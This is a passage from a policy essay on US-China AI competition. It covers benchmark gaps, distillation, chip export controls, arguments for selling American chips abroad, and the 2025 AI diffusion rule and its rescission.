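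Developers also choose which results to publish. Moonshot listed 35 benchmarks for Kimi K3. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) counts 19 on which it beat GPT-5.6 Sol and 12 on which it beat Claude Fable 5. Mowshowitz notes that Moonshot ran Kimi K3 at maximum effort on all of them, which usually meant letting it write much more text per task than its American rivals did. He thinks Kimi K3 does better on benchmarks than in practice, and puts it at least four months behind, with a median guess of six.

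Distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, makes the gap smaller than it would be if Chinese companies relied on their own research. According to Anthropic, some of them open thousands of fraudulent accounts with American providers to collect answers from their models. A former researcher at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, described this as a shortcut that saves companies from building their own supply of training data. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the complaint because it sells such models, but it also cites a Chinese state-owned outlet that called distillation a "back door" on which the country's laboratories depend.

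Distillation can shrink a gap but can't easily close it. A Chinese developer has to wait until an American company releases a model, then collect its answers and train on them, which probably takes months. The Chinese model also learns most about tasks that the American model is willing to do, which could explain Kimi K3's uneven results. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a reason for its weakness at exploiting software flaws. American companies try to stop their public models from helping with such attacks, so there would be fewer good examples to copy.

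American chips also narrow the gap. Anthropic cites reports that DeepSeek trained its latest model on American chips that the United States bans from sale to China, and that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their flagship models on controlled chips in Southeast Asian data centers. Most of the estimates therefore reflect how Chinese companies perform with a limited supply of American hardware. What those companies could do with Huawei's chips alone matters more for judging a complete ban, but the estimates don't measure that.

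### The same gap as evidence for opposite policies

After Kimi K3 appeared, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote that China had caught up and that the usual estimate of a six-to-eight-month lag was out of date, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) described American AI policy as at a "crucial crossroads". Opponents of the controls can argue that if China is only months behind after four years of restrictions, they have failed and American companies have lost sales for nothing. Huang has called the controls a failure.

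Supporters of the controls start from the same number. Transformer says the controls helped create a tenfold advantage in compute and, through it, a lead of about seven months, which it calls critical. Anthropic argues that the gap is small because Chinese companies have got around the controls, and that the government should therefore close the remaining routes. By this reasoning, a large gap would show that the controls work and a small one that they need tightening, so the argument is hard to refute unless supporters say in advance how large the gap should be.

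| View | Gap with free sales | Gap with the controls of 2022 to 2026 | Gap after closing the remaining routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls work but leak | None, or a Chinese lead | Several months | 12 to 24 months |
| Controls make little difference | Several months | Several months | Several months |
| Controls spur Chinese efficiency | Longer than now | Several months | The same or shorter |

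All three views predict the middle column, the only one anyone has observed, so a gap of four or eight months can't settle the argument by itself. Anthropic takes a position on the first column, saying that without the controls China would have had everything it needed to match or surpass American AI. The second view is plausible if Chinese companies progress mostly through published research, good engineers and distillation, all of which would exist under free trade.

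The history of the gap is weak evidence of whether the controls work. Epoch AI's data begin in January 2023, three months after the first controls, so there is no earlier gap to compare. The delay fell from 14 months in 2024 to four in July 2026 while Washington tightened several of the rules, which may suggest the controls are failing. However, American progress sped up in those years, which shortens any delay measured in months, and Washington also loosened its limits on the H20 and H200 in 2025 and 2026. Grunewald estimates that controls on chip sales take one to two and a half years to affect new models, so the gap in any given month partly reflects older rules.

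The third column is easier to test, because the United States began closing two of the routes at about the same time. In November 2026 the Commerce Department introduced its rule against remote access, while American companies were cracking down on distillation. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* says Chinese developers suddenly face pressure from both. Z.ai has delayed its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026). Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to 12 or more if it loses all its computing power abroad, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

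Moonshot's forecast gives a rough idea of how much the gap could widen. If a company releases a model every six months, each 4.4 months behind the frontier at release, its delay rises from 4.4 to 10.4 months between releases and averages 7.4. With a release every 12 months, the delay averages 10.4 months, even if each new model is as close to the frontier at release. The effect on China as a whole would be smaller, because other companies release models in between. If the delay hardly changes by the end of 2027 despite strict enforcement, Anthropic's forecast of 12 to 24 months will look wrong.

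Even a wider gap wouldn't show whether the loss of rented chips or the crackdown on distillation had caused it. Losing rented chips can interrupt training at once, so the timing of the delays won't separate the two causes. The kind of weakness might, because building a larger base model takes a great deal of compute, while distillation mostly helps with the later training that improves how a model uses what it has learned. Mowshowitz judged that Kimi K3 was already further behind in its base model than in this later training. If the next Chinese models have weak base models but are still good at coding, the lack of chips is the more likely cause, whereas if their base models keep improving but their coding skills stall, the crackdown on distillation is.

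Comparing Chinese companies could also help test the case for chip controls. DeepSeek is moving much of its work to Huawei's chips, while Alibaba and ByteDance have relied on American chips abroad. The case would be much weaker if DeepSeek kept up with American models while training only on Huawei's chips and without distillation. It would be stronger if the companies that lose access to American chips fell behind those that keep it.

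The forecasting group Sentinel gives a 73 percent chance that a Chinese model will score at least 160 on Epoch AI's index by March 2027. An American model first passed that score in April 2026, so if no Chinese model reached it by March, the gap would be more than ten months. A Chinese model that reached it in late February would still be about ten months behind.

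## The argument that urgency favors selling American chips worldwide

The lock-in argument has a deadline too, but it comes from the market. Its supporters think most countries will soon settle on either an American or a Chinese supplier of AI, so the United States should sell as much as it can before they do. The argument has four premises:

1. Countries are choosing their AI suppliers now.
2. Early choices are costly to reverse.
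3. A country that can't buy American chips will buy from Huawei instead.
4. Countries that depend on American technology give the United States revenue, a say over technical standards and political leverage.

Several companies that made this case in early 2025 opposed the Biden administration's diffusion rule, which would have required licenses for AI chips worldwide. Ken Glueck, an executive vice president at the cloud company Oracle, predicted in *Flood the Zone or Circle the Wagons* (2024) that the rule would hand most advanced AI projects abroad to China. In *America Last* (2025), he wrote that American firms should flood the world market, "cutting off the air supply for our Chinese competitors", and that countries left short of chips "will simply go elsewhere".

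Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, was more concerned with customers' expectations. In Microsoft's *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep*, from February 2025, he wrote that a cloud business depends on customers' confidence that they can buy more computing power later. He said the rule's limits had shaken that confidence in countries such as Poland, India and Singapore, which he thought would obviously turn to China. He compared the danger to China's rise in 5G mobile networks. Ned Finkle, NVIDIA's vice president of government affairs, had argued for the last premise in January, calling American leadership in computing and software "a cornerstone of American strength and influence worldwide".

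The Trump administration took up the argument. Its AI adviser, David Sacks, said that a country refused the American technology stack, which includes chips, data centers, models and applications, adopts the Chinese one, according to a transcript on Dailymotion. Sacks said the United States would have won if American technology had 80 percent of the world market in five years, and lost if Huawei's chips and DeepSeek's models did. MeriTalk reported that he also wanted American technology to "become the standard". His colleague Sriram Krishnan said that for winning the race, "the metric is market share", according to Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025).

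### A market deadline, not an AGI deadline

None of these men gave the approach of AGI as a reason to sell. Glueck did mention AGI, but as a reason for controls. In *Export Control Diffusion Confusion* (2025), he wrote that the United States must control two uses of AI chips abroad: designing weapons of mass destruction and developing leading models that could become AGI. A month later he wrote that "there is no AI crisis that can't wait 90 days", which is hard to reconcile with the anonymous official's view that every minute counts.

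Sacks sounded more urgent in Fox Business' *Trump's top tech expert warns US can't get complacent in AI competition*, where he said Americans would be "kicking ourselves" if they didn't saturate world demand "while we have this market to ourselves". But he was describing a temporary lack of competition, which could end whether or not anyone builds AGI.

| Speaker | Sales outside China | Sales to China | Reason for urgency |
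|---|---|---|---|
| Glueck, Oracle | Flood the market | Keep the latest chips out | Chinese cloud companies will serve the buyers America turns away |
| Smith, Microsoft | No caps, but keep security standards | Keep advanced AI from adversaries | Customers doubt they can get chips later |
| Finkle, Nvidia | No worldwide limits | Not discussed | The rule was already hurting American interests |
| Sacks, White House | Meet all demand | Older chips only | American firms have the market to themselves for now |
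| Krishnan, White House | Most of the world on American technology | Not discussed | Market share decides the race |
| Huang, Nvidia | The world's AI infrastructure on American technology | Compete, within security limits | Bans push China to build its own industry |

The two camps therefore mean different things by "race". Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, told Huang on December 3, 2026, that the race was "not simply about market share" and that someone would win control of "machine intelligence", according to Hendrix's (2026) *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*. A market can matter a great deal even if no one wins control of machine intelligence, so the lock-in argument could be right even if AGI is decades away.

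### How a country would come to depend on American AI

CUDA, Nvidia's programming software, is the usual example of lock-in. Programmers usually describe a model in a general framework such as PyTorch, which passes each step to a kernel, a ready-made routine that engineers have tuned for a particular chip. Nvidia and its customers have built up kernels for its chips over nearly two decades. Before a model can move to another company's chip, someone has to supply equivalent kernels, make them fast and check that the model still gives the right answers. Others may have already done this work for an ordinary model, but a company that wrote its own kernels has to rewrite them.

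Habit also makes Nvidia's chips harder to replace. Students learn on them because employers use them, and employers use them partly because they can hire people with that training. New research code usually runs on Nvidia's chips first. A government that chooses Huawei's chips therefore needs engineers with rarer skills and may wait longer to use new methods.

Data centers and cloud services also make it hard for customers to switch suppliers. Owners design a data center's power supply, cooling and networks around particular equipment, and often sign contracts for years ahead. A bank that rents computing power stores its data with the cloud company and builds its applications around that company's services, so switching to another provider means rewriting software and repeating security checks. Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025)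 notes that cloud companies built worldwide networks partly because some countries require data to stay within their borders and because distance slows the service. An American company that can't install AI chips in a country may therefore lose customers there even if it has plenty of chips in its American data centers.

### Evidence that customers can switch

DeepSeek's move to Huawei's Ascend chips shows that a determined company can run its models without Nvidia's. The move took DeepSeek, one of China's best laboratories, more than a year, and few foreign ministries or banks could have managed it. They may not have to repeat all that work, because DeepSeek published its code, which will make switching easier for others.

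Customers can also leave CUDA without leaving American technology. Google and Amazon design their own chips, which don't run CUDA, and by Stanford's figures the two companies together accounted for 29 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. A customer who switches from Nvidia's chips to Google's reduces Nvidia's sales without weakening the United States.

Chinese models running on American chips complicate the argument further. Sacks described Huawei's chips and DeepSeek's models as a single Chinese stack, but anyone can run DeepSeek's published models on Nvidia's hardware. Selling more chips to a company in Jakarta that does so won't make it choose an American model, and might make the Chinese one cheaper to run.

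The mixture makes Sacks's 80 percent target hard to apply. Nvidia, Google and Amazon together had 96 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so the United States was already far above the target in chips. The Chinese share could grow from at most 4 percent to 20 percent, and the result would still count as a win by Sacks's standard. The outcome is much less certain in models, but export controls on chips affect models only indirectly.

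Customers also replace AI chips every few years and keep buying more. If a country's AI computing capacity grows 3.3-fold a year, as the world's does, it will be about 36 times larger after three years, and the chips the country has today will supply only about 3 percent of it. The country will choose its supplier for the rest later. An early sale can influence those choices through software, staff and contracts, but owning the chips won't by itself keep a customer with the same supplier for long.

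This weakens the comparison with 5G that Smith and Sacks both made. A telephone company expects to keep its radio equipment for many years, and new equipment has to work with what is already on the towers. Huawei could also supply 5G equipment in quantity, at a good price, to anyone who wanted it, which it can't yet do with AI chips.

### Whether Huawei could have filled the refused orders

The diffusion rule would have let most countries import 50,000 H100-equivalents each by 2027, or 100,000 if they signed an agreement with Washington, and trusted cloud companies could have exceeded those limits. Huawei was expected to produce about 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026. If it had exported all of them, leaving none for its Chinese customers, it could have supplied another 50,000 each to only 17 of the roughly 143 countries that Glueck counted in the rule's middle group. Huawei instead postponed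 its sales abroad because it couldn't meet demand at home.

Sacks's remark that American firms had the market to themselves fits these figures better than his claim that countries turn to China whenever Washington refuses them. In 2025 and 2026 many of those countries would have had to wait, rent from an American cloud company or make do with fewer chips. Some might have bought a small Huawei system for a government project, which would have mattered more for diplomacy than for computing power.

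Glueck conceded that Chinese chips might be inferior "for now", but argued that buyers could make up for this by using more of them. He also argued that customers turned away by the United States would give Chinese manufacturers the money to improve, so Beijing wouldn't have to subsidize them. The first argument doesn't work while Huawei is short of chips, because using more of them makes the shortage worse. The second is more plausible over a decade, because foreign orders can't make Chinese memory factories expand quickly but could justify bigger factories for the 2030s.

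Critics of the diffusion rule also cited drones as a precedent, arguing that Chinese drones spread around the world after the United States restricted its own exports (Breaking Defense, 2025). But Chinese companies could make drones cheaply and in very large numbers. Huawei can't yet do the same with AI chips, so the precedent is more relevant to the 2030s than to the orders Washington might have refused in 2025.

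### Leverage, and what a short timeline does to it

The claim that refused buyers will go to Huawei is in tension with the claim that dependence gives Washington leverage. A threat to cut off chips works only on a country that can't easily replace them, but refusing to sell to such a country does little to help Huawei. The argument can rely on both claims only if countries can choose freely now but will find it hard to switch suppliers later.

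To have leverage, Washington must also be able to refuse sales. The Carnegie Endowment distinguishes three aims of policy: controlling the technology, promoting American products, and using chips to win concessions. It warned in May 2025 that if Washington dropped all limits outside the arms-embargoed countries, it would lose its leverage over countries that could side with either the United States or China. Bargaining with every country would be difficult too, because the government would have too few officials to handle dozens of negotiations and thousands of licensing decisions.

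Countries can also anticipate American leverage and try to reduce it. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* suggests that countries in the rule's middle group might "de-risk" from Washington, much as Western governments have tried to rely less on China, and might turn to open models to escape American control. The analysis covers countries whose supply Washington rations, but a country that buys freely has a similar reason to keep a second supplier if it expects threats later.

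If AGI is only two or three years away, habits and contracts have little time to form. Chips are also scarce, so a chip that goes to a foreign owner in 2027 is one an American laboratory can't use. Huang partly accepts this. In his *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) to the Senate committee, he said America should get the most advanced chips first and more of them than any other country. That principle limits worldwide sales whenever Nvidia can't meet all the demand.

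A short timeline is a better reason to build American-run data centers abroad than to sell chips outright. Glueck pointed out that a cloud company owns and operates its chips, so it knows where they are and how customers use them. If AGI arrived in 2028, a country served by such data centers would depend on American companies for access to it. Washington could still restrict that access, whereas it couldn't stop a country that owned its chips from using them. The Carnegie Endowment's objection would still apply, since data centers in the Gulf would put a strategic technology in countries that don't share American interests.

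### Why selling to China is a different case

The two camps are closer on sales outside China than their rhetoric suggests. Anthropic's 2028 paper accepts such sales, and Amodei and Pottinger would have let riskier countries buy chips under security conditions. On the other side, Smith wanted to keep the diffusion rule's security standards for data centers, and Glueck wrote that there was "no daylight" between the technology industry and China hawks on the need to beat China. The remaining dispute is over how many chips to sell and on what terms.

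They disagree more sharply about China. In July 2025 Sacks opposed selling China the best American chips but wanted to compete with Huawei there, and called Nvidia's H20 a "deprecated chip", according to Lowe (2025), *US Shouldn’t Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says*. That month Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told CNBC that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to the American technology stack.

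Huang has argued for years that chip sales make China dependent and that bans strengthen its chipmakers. He repeated the point about bans to House members on December 1, 2026, and said the United States couldn't "cede AI infrastructure leadership to China", according to ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). He accepted that national security requires some limits on sales.

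The premises are weaker for China than for other countries because Beijing already prefers Chinese suppliers. Mueller, in *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder*, points to a $47 billion state chip fund launched in May 2024 and to official pressure on Chinese companies not to buy from Nvidia. He still opposes the controls, arguing that they help Beijing become self-sufficient by cutting off private Chinese companies that would gladly buy American chips. But those companies can come to depend on American chips only as far as Beijing allows.

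Rhodium Group estimated the ratio of American to Chinese compute in 2030 under two policies. In one, the US government lets Chinese companies rent computing power from large American cloud companies. In the other, it enforces strict controls and withdraws the licenses for Nvidia's H200.

| American policy | Compute gap in 2030 if Chinese chip production grows slowly | Compute gap in 2030 if it grows quickly |
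|---|---|---|
| Rental through American cloud companies | Fivefold | Threefold |
| Strict controls | Seventeenfold | Fivefold |

If Huang is entirely right that strict controls make Chinese production grow quickly and a looser policy keeps it slow, the gap in 2030 is fivefold under either policy. In 2027, however, it is twelvefold under strict controls and sevenfold with rentals. On these estimates, even the best case for Huang's policy only matches strict controls by 2030. Someone who expects AGI before then therefore has reason to prefer the controls, but someone who expects it in 2040 might not, because a China with a strong chip industry could keep closing the gap.

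### What the sellers stand to gain

Every company quoted here makes money if its argument prevails. Fortune (2025) reported that when the diffusion rule came out, Nvidia earned more abroad than in the United States and got 17 percent of its revenue from China. It also reported that Nvidia, Microsoft and Oracle had lobbied against the rule. Huang has put China's AI market at $50 billion. Microsoft planned to spend $80 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, more than half of it in the United States, and Smith had just announced a $700 million expansion in Poland, one of the countries whose treatment he protested.

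In December 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of boosting Nvidia's profits for years at the expense of national security. The committee had called him in after reports that smugglers were getting Nvidia chips into China and that Megaspeed, a Singapore customer, might have diverted some. Huang said he hadn't believed Megaspeed was diverting chips and that, to his knowledge, Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it believed was diverting them.

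These interests are a reason to check the companies' claims. Outsiders can't easily confirm Smith's report that customers were losing confidence. The claim that Huawei would quickly replace American suppliers is easier to check, and Huawei's production figures are evidence against it. Glueck's admission that Chinese chips may be inferior is more credible because it came from a company that wanted to stress the Chinese threat.

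Nvidia's interest also differs from that of the United States. Ahmed (2026), in *Jensen Huang’s five-page statement sheds light on Nvidia’s next steps*, connects Huang's statement to the company's need to keep CUDA relevant. The United States benefits if other countries use American chips, but has much less reason to care whether Nvidia, Google or Amazon supplies them. Mueller questions the motives of those who favor controls, saying that leading AI laboratories support them because they want protection from competitors.

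### The AI Action Plan and the export program

The Trump administration adopted the lock-in argument in its AI Action Plan, which it presented on July 23, 2025, at an event cohosted by Sacks's podcast (Fortune, 2025). The plan called for exporting the whole American technology stack to friendly countries so that they wouldn't turn to rivals. It also called for stricter enforcement of the chip controls on adversaries. President Trump signed Executive Order 14320 the same day, directing the Commerce Department to set up an export program.

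Companies apply to the program in consortia. Each of the first consortia had to offer a package covering hardware, data preparation, models, security and applications. American commercial diplomats then present the approved packages to foreign buyers as a "menu". If a buyer chooses one, the sellers get faster export control reviews, help from American officials in dealing with the foreign government, and priority referrals for federal financing, according to Stan (2026), in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*. "SI" is the administration's abbreviation for super intelligence. The Commerce Department is setting up an office that the International Trade Administration's *National SI Center* (2026) describes as the main national gateway for such exports.

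By July 2026 the program had drawn 78 applications, three times as many as officials had expected, according to *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026). Officials also warned that the Commerce and State departments were short of staff for this kind of work. On November 16, nearly 16 months after the order, the Commerce Department named the first 33 consortia.

The list shows that American companies want the government's help, but not that foreign governments are buying. A designation makes a package available to foreign buyers, but the program will add to American market share only through sales that wouldn't have happened without it. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It’s Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, had warned in June against using the program to approve deals that companies would pursue anyway. Salesforce, which leads one of the 33 consortia,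 says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries, so some of its future sales would probably happen without the program.

A second phase opened for applications on November 30, letting companies seek support for single deals without offering the full stack. This should suit buyers who want American chips but not American models, though such deals will tie them less closely to the United States than the full stack would.

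The administration also tightened controls on the day it named the consortia. Johnson (2026) reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the new rule required licenses for AI chip sales to five more countries and restricted sales to data centers run by third parties. A consortium selling to one of those five countries may get a faster review under the export program, but before November it wouldn't have needed a license to sell there.

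## The diffusion rule of January 2025 and its rescission

The Biden administration tried to combine denial and lock-in in one regulation. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the diffusion rule, would have kept AI chips out of China and allowed limited exports to most other countries, with more for buyers who accepted American security conditions. It took effect on January 13, 2025, a week before President Trump's inauguration, but exporters had until May 15 to comply. On May 13 the Trump administration announced that it was dropping the rule, so its main requirements never applied.

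### Three groups of countries

Before 2025, companies in most of the world could buy AI chips without an American license. The diffusion rule required a license for every destination but relaxed that requirement to varying degrees.

The United States and 18 partners, including Japan, Taiwan, Germany and the United Kingdom, formed the most favored group. BIS chose countries whose governments had taken steps to stop chips from being diverted, and whose companies were likely to use advanced AI in ways that served shared interests. Companies based there could generally buy chips without a license once they certified that they would follow certain conditions.

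BIS kept its existing presumption of denial for the most restricted group, Macau and 22 arms-embargoed countries, including China, Russia and Iran. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* lists them all. All other countries fell into a middle group, which Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) described as running "from Switzerland to Saudi Arabia".

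The limits depended on where a company was headquartered as well as where its data center was. A Polish company couldn't avoid the middle group's limits by putting its data center in Germany, because the exemption covered only companies whose ultimate parent was also in a favored country.

### What a Polish company could have imported

BIS set the limits in total processing performance, added up over all the chips a buyer received. It had used the same measure for single chips since 2023. A country in the middle group could receive chips totaling 790 million points from 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100s. One H100 counts for about 15,800 points, a rate that also converts the other limits into chips. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), a plain-text copy of the regulation, gives the figures for each route open to a data center company in Poland.

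| Route | Limit, in H100-equivalents | Whose limit |
|---|---|---|
| No license | About 1,700 a year | The company's own |
| Ordinary license | About 50,000 in total from 2025 to 2027 | Shared by all licensed buyers in Poland |
| Ordinary license after an agreement between Warsaw and Washington | Up to about 100,000 in total | Shared by all licensed buyers in Poland |
| Approved national operator | About 100,000 by the end of 2025, 270,000 by the end of 2026 and 320,000 in 2027 | The company's own, for its data centers in Poland |

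Suppose the company wanted 20,000 H100s. Without a license it could import about 5,100 over three years, if it bought them directly from an exporter instead of through a distributor. With a license it could import all 20,000, but they would use up 40 percent of Poland's cap. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would presume in favor of such applications until the cap was full and then deny them. If the company became an approved operator, its chips would no longer count against the national cap, according to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025).

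The regulation was unclear about how much help an approved operator would need from its government. One passage allowed BIS to seek assurances from that government first, while another made approval depend on an arrangement between that government and the United States.

The limits look less arbitrary when converted into training time. An H100 can perform about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second. If training uses 40 percent of that, the 1,700 chips allowed under the small-order exception would take almost five years to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the threshold at which BIS began to control models. The 50,000 chips of a full national cap would take about two months. The exception was therefore of little use for training a leading model, but a country could have trained one by gathering its whole allocation in one place.

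### American companies abroad

Companies based in the favored countries could apply for a universal approval, which let them build data centers anywhere outside the embargoed group. Approved companies could place no more than 25 percent of their AI computing power in middle-group countries and no more than 7 percent in any one of them. American companies also had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States.

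An American cloud company that owned a million H100-equivalents could thus have installed 70,000 in Poland, more than the country's entire default cap, without any of them counting against it. A Polish bank could have rented those chips or used American models running on them, since BIS placed no new limits on access to models over the internet. SemiAnalysis' *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* (2025) observed that the rule arguably made it easier for Microsoft, Google and Amazon to deploy chips in trusted countries.

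### The control on model weights

BIS also restricted model weights for the first time, because a limit on chips does little good if someone can copy the finished model. The control covered closed models, whose developers don't publish the weights, if training took at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations. BIS would presume against granting a license for companies based outside the favored countries. The control also covered models trained abroad on chips under American jurisdiction.

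BIS exempted published weights, judging that their benefits outweighed their risks for the time being. It also exempted any closed model that was less capable than the best published one, because nobody would have reason to steal it. Under this second exemption, the American control would have covered fewer models each time a Chinese company published a stronger one. By Epoch AI's measure, the best published models trailed closed ones by an average of about four months in 2026, so the control might have covered little more than the newest American models.

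### Trading chips for security and dependence

Approved operators had to meet a long list of conditions to place large chip orders. They had to follow the security standard the US government sets for its most sensitive unclassified cloud services and have an outside audit every year. Their server rooms couldn't have windows. Operators had to report their chips to BIS twice a year, and those with national approval had to show they could verify that the chips were still in the right country, for instance by timing signals to nearby servers. They also couldn't train a model above the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold in a middle-group country without permission.

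These conditions fit the denial argument, since they made it harder for China to obtain chips through third countries. CSIS thought the caps fit it too. It read them as an admission that Washington couldn't police every buyer. In its reading, Washington therefore wanted to limit the spare computing power that might end up in China.

Other conditions served the lock-in argument. An approved operator could get far more American chips than an ordinary buyer, but it had to show that it no longer depended on advanced AI chips or networking equipment from companies based in China, such as Huawei. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) combined the two aims in one sentence, which were to avoid offshoring the technology and to ensure that "the world's AI runs on American rails". The guiding question of Heim's *Understanding the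 Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), a RAND paper published a day after the announcement, was whether export controls could create a global AI ecosystem led by the United States.

A cloud company in Warsaw or Riyadh would accept audits and give up Chinese equipment in exchange for American chips only if it couldn't get as many good chips elsewhere. Huawei's chip shortage made it reasonable to assume that companies would have no such alternative from 2025 to 2027.

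### How far the rule rested on AGI being near

In the preamble, BIS justified the rule by citing military uses of AI, cyberattacks, mass surveillance and the danger that models would help untrained people make chemical or biological weapons. Government experts had concluded that the next generation of models, those trained with 10<sup>26</sup> operations, would significantly lower the barriers to such activities. The preamble never mentions AGI, and the experts' forecast, which concerned models expected within months, would have justified some controls even if AGI were decades off.

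BIS set the approved operators' limits so that their clusters would stay about 12 months, or one generation, behind what it expected the most advanced models to need. The limits therefore rose eightfold between the first quarter of 2025 and 2027. BIS argued that releasing the technology in stages would give people time to understand each generation's risks and develop safeguards before the largest clusters spread around the world. This resembles Amodei's argument for using a lead to gain time for safety.

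In Henry Farrell's terms, the text rests on the bet on scaling and doesn't need the bet on AGI.

Some of the officials behind the rule expected AGI soon. Ben Buchanan told Ezra Klein of The New York Times in March 2025 that systems fitting the term would probably arrive within a couple of years, quite likely during Trump's presidency. His prediction and the anonymous official's remark that every minute counted suggest that short timelines added to the urgency inside the White House. The end of Biden's term explains the timing equally well, because his administration had only a week left to issue the rule.

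Anthropic connected the rule to its own forecast more openly. In its submission to the government, it called the framework a chance to extend America's lead in "powerful AI" by keeping the necessary infrastructure from China, and to set standards for the rest of the world. Anthropic expected powerful AI by 2027 and could support the rule for that reason, but BIS had made its case without relying on that date.

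### The insult to partners

Ten of the European Union's 27 members were in the favored group and the other 17 were in the middle group. Rhodium Group noted that this split fractured the EU's internal market. A German company that bought chips under the exemption had to promise not to transfer them to Poland without permission. The default cap was the same for every middle-group country, so India could license no more chips than Malta.

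*Computational Resource Control*, published by the Indian defense institute MP-IDSA, criticized BIS for not clearly explaining how it calculated the national allocations. It also noted that countries like India would have to align their export policies with Washington's to get more computing power. Harithas (2025), writing for CSIS, thought middle-group countries might respond by jointly building a "Third Way", a set of chips, software and models good enough to give them some independence from both the United States and China.

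Defenders could reply that the groups reflected how well each country prevented diversion, and that a government could double its cap by giving assurances. BIS also promised to review the allocations every year. These points answer the complaint about quantity better than the complaint about status, because the regulation contained a procedure for raising a country's cap but none for joining the favored group. A NATO ally such as Poland could therefore cooperate fully and still remain in the middle group.

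The uniform cap is the hardest part of the rule to defend. It made sense as a default that would push governments and companies toward security agreements, but it was a poor estimate of what India needed.

### The paperwork and the fixed caps

BIS expected the rule to produce 800 more submissions and estimated that an ordinary application would take 29.6 minutes. If all 800 were ordinary applications, applicants worldwide would spend a total of about 400 more hours a year filling in forms. This figure excludes the audits, guards, equipment changes and negotiations needed to qualify as an approved operator, which were presumably what worried the industry.

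Supporters replied that the exceptions would spare most buyers, and that one universal approval would replace many separate licenses. The effect depended on the country. Saudi buyers had needed a license for advanced chips since October 2023, so the exception for small orders would have made purchases easier for them, but every requirement was new for Polish buyers, who had not needed a license before.

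Rhodium Group also warned that the caps could become obsolete as AI changed. The national cap was especially vulnerable because it stayed the same for three years, while the world's AI computing capacity was more than tripling every year. The rising limits for approved operators partly addressed this objection, but they also made the system depend heavily on how quickly BIS, with its few hundred employees, could approve operators.

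### The push toward Huawei

Nvidia, Oracle and Microsoft argued that buyers who were refused American chips would turn to China. Huawei's shortage of chips is the best reply for the years the rule covered, but the rule also left those buyers two ways to keep using American technology. Rhodium Group noted that less advanced chips such as Nvidia's H20 didn't count against the caps, so a country that had used up its allocation could still buy American hardware for running models. American cloud companies could also serve customers in that country from their own data centers.

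The requirement to drop Chinese equipment could have weakened these replies. An operator that already relied on Huawei's network equipment would have had to replace some of it to gain approval, and one that found this too expensive might have stayed with Huawei. No one knows how many operators would have done so, because the rule ended before any had to choose.

The companies also objected to different things. The location limits most hurt American cloud companies that planned to build much of their new capacity abroad, while Nvidia lost sales whenever a buyer reached a cap. By contrast, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a think tank that does not sell chips, recommended in April that Washington balance its restrictions with efforts to promote American computing power and AI to its partners.

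### The rescission of May 13, 2025

BIS said it dropped the rule mainly because the requirements would have stifled American innovation and burdened companies, and because they would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, promised a "bold, inclusive strategy" for sharing American AI with trusted countries while keeping it from adversaries (quoted in Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*).

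The announcement only began the rescission. BIS told its enforcement officials not to apply the rule and said it would publish a formal notice and later a replacement, according to the law firm alert *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule*. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs* noted that BIS did not say when the replacement would come or what it would contain.

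Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) lists three guidance documents that BIS issued the same day. One described warning signs that a buyer might be passing chips on to China. Another covered the use of American chips to train AI models for Chinese companies, including chips in data centers outside China. The guidance created no new regulations, but Mondaq's *US Export Controls on AI Diffusion Officially Paused* explains that companies still had to take it seriously because some license requirements apply only when an exporter knows about a forbidden use, and an official warning makes it much harder to claim ignorance.

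The third document concerned Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D chips. American rules forbid people to deal in goods they know were made or exported in violation of the controls. BIS reasoned that Huawei had probably developed or produced these chips with American technology and without the necessary license, so anyone who used them risked a penalty. In the first version of its press release, BIS said that using Ascend chips anywhere in the world broke American rules. Within days it substituted a milder version that warned of the risks.

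This guidance was in one respect broader than the diffusion rule. The rule would have asked only approved operators to give up Chinese AI chips, in return for more American ones. The guidance warned every potential buyer of Ascend chips and offered nothing in exchange. The administration had dropped the limits on American sales but kept or even strengthened the pressure against buying from Huawei.

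### Whether the rule was ever removed or replaced

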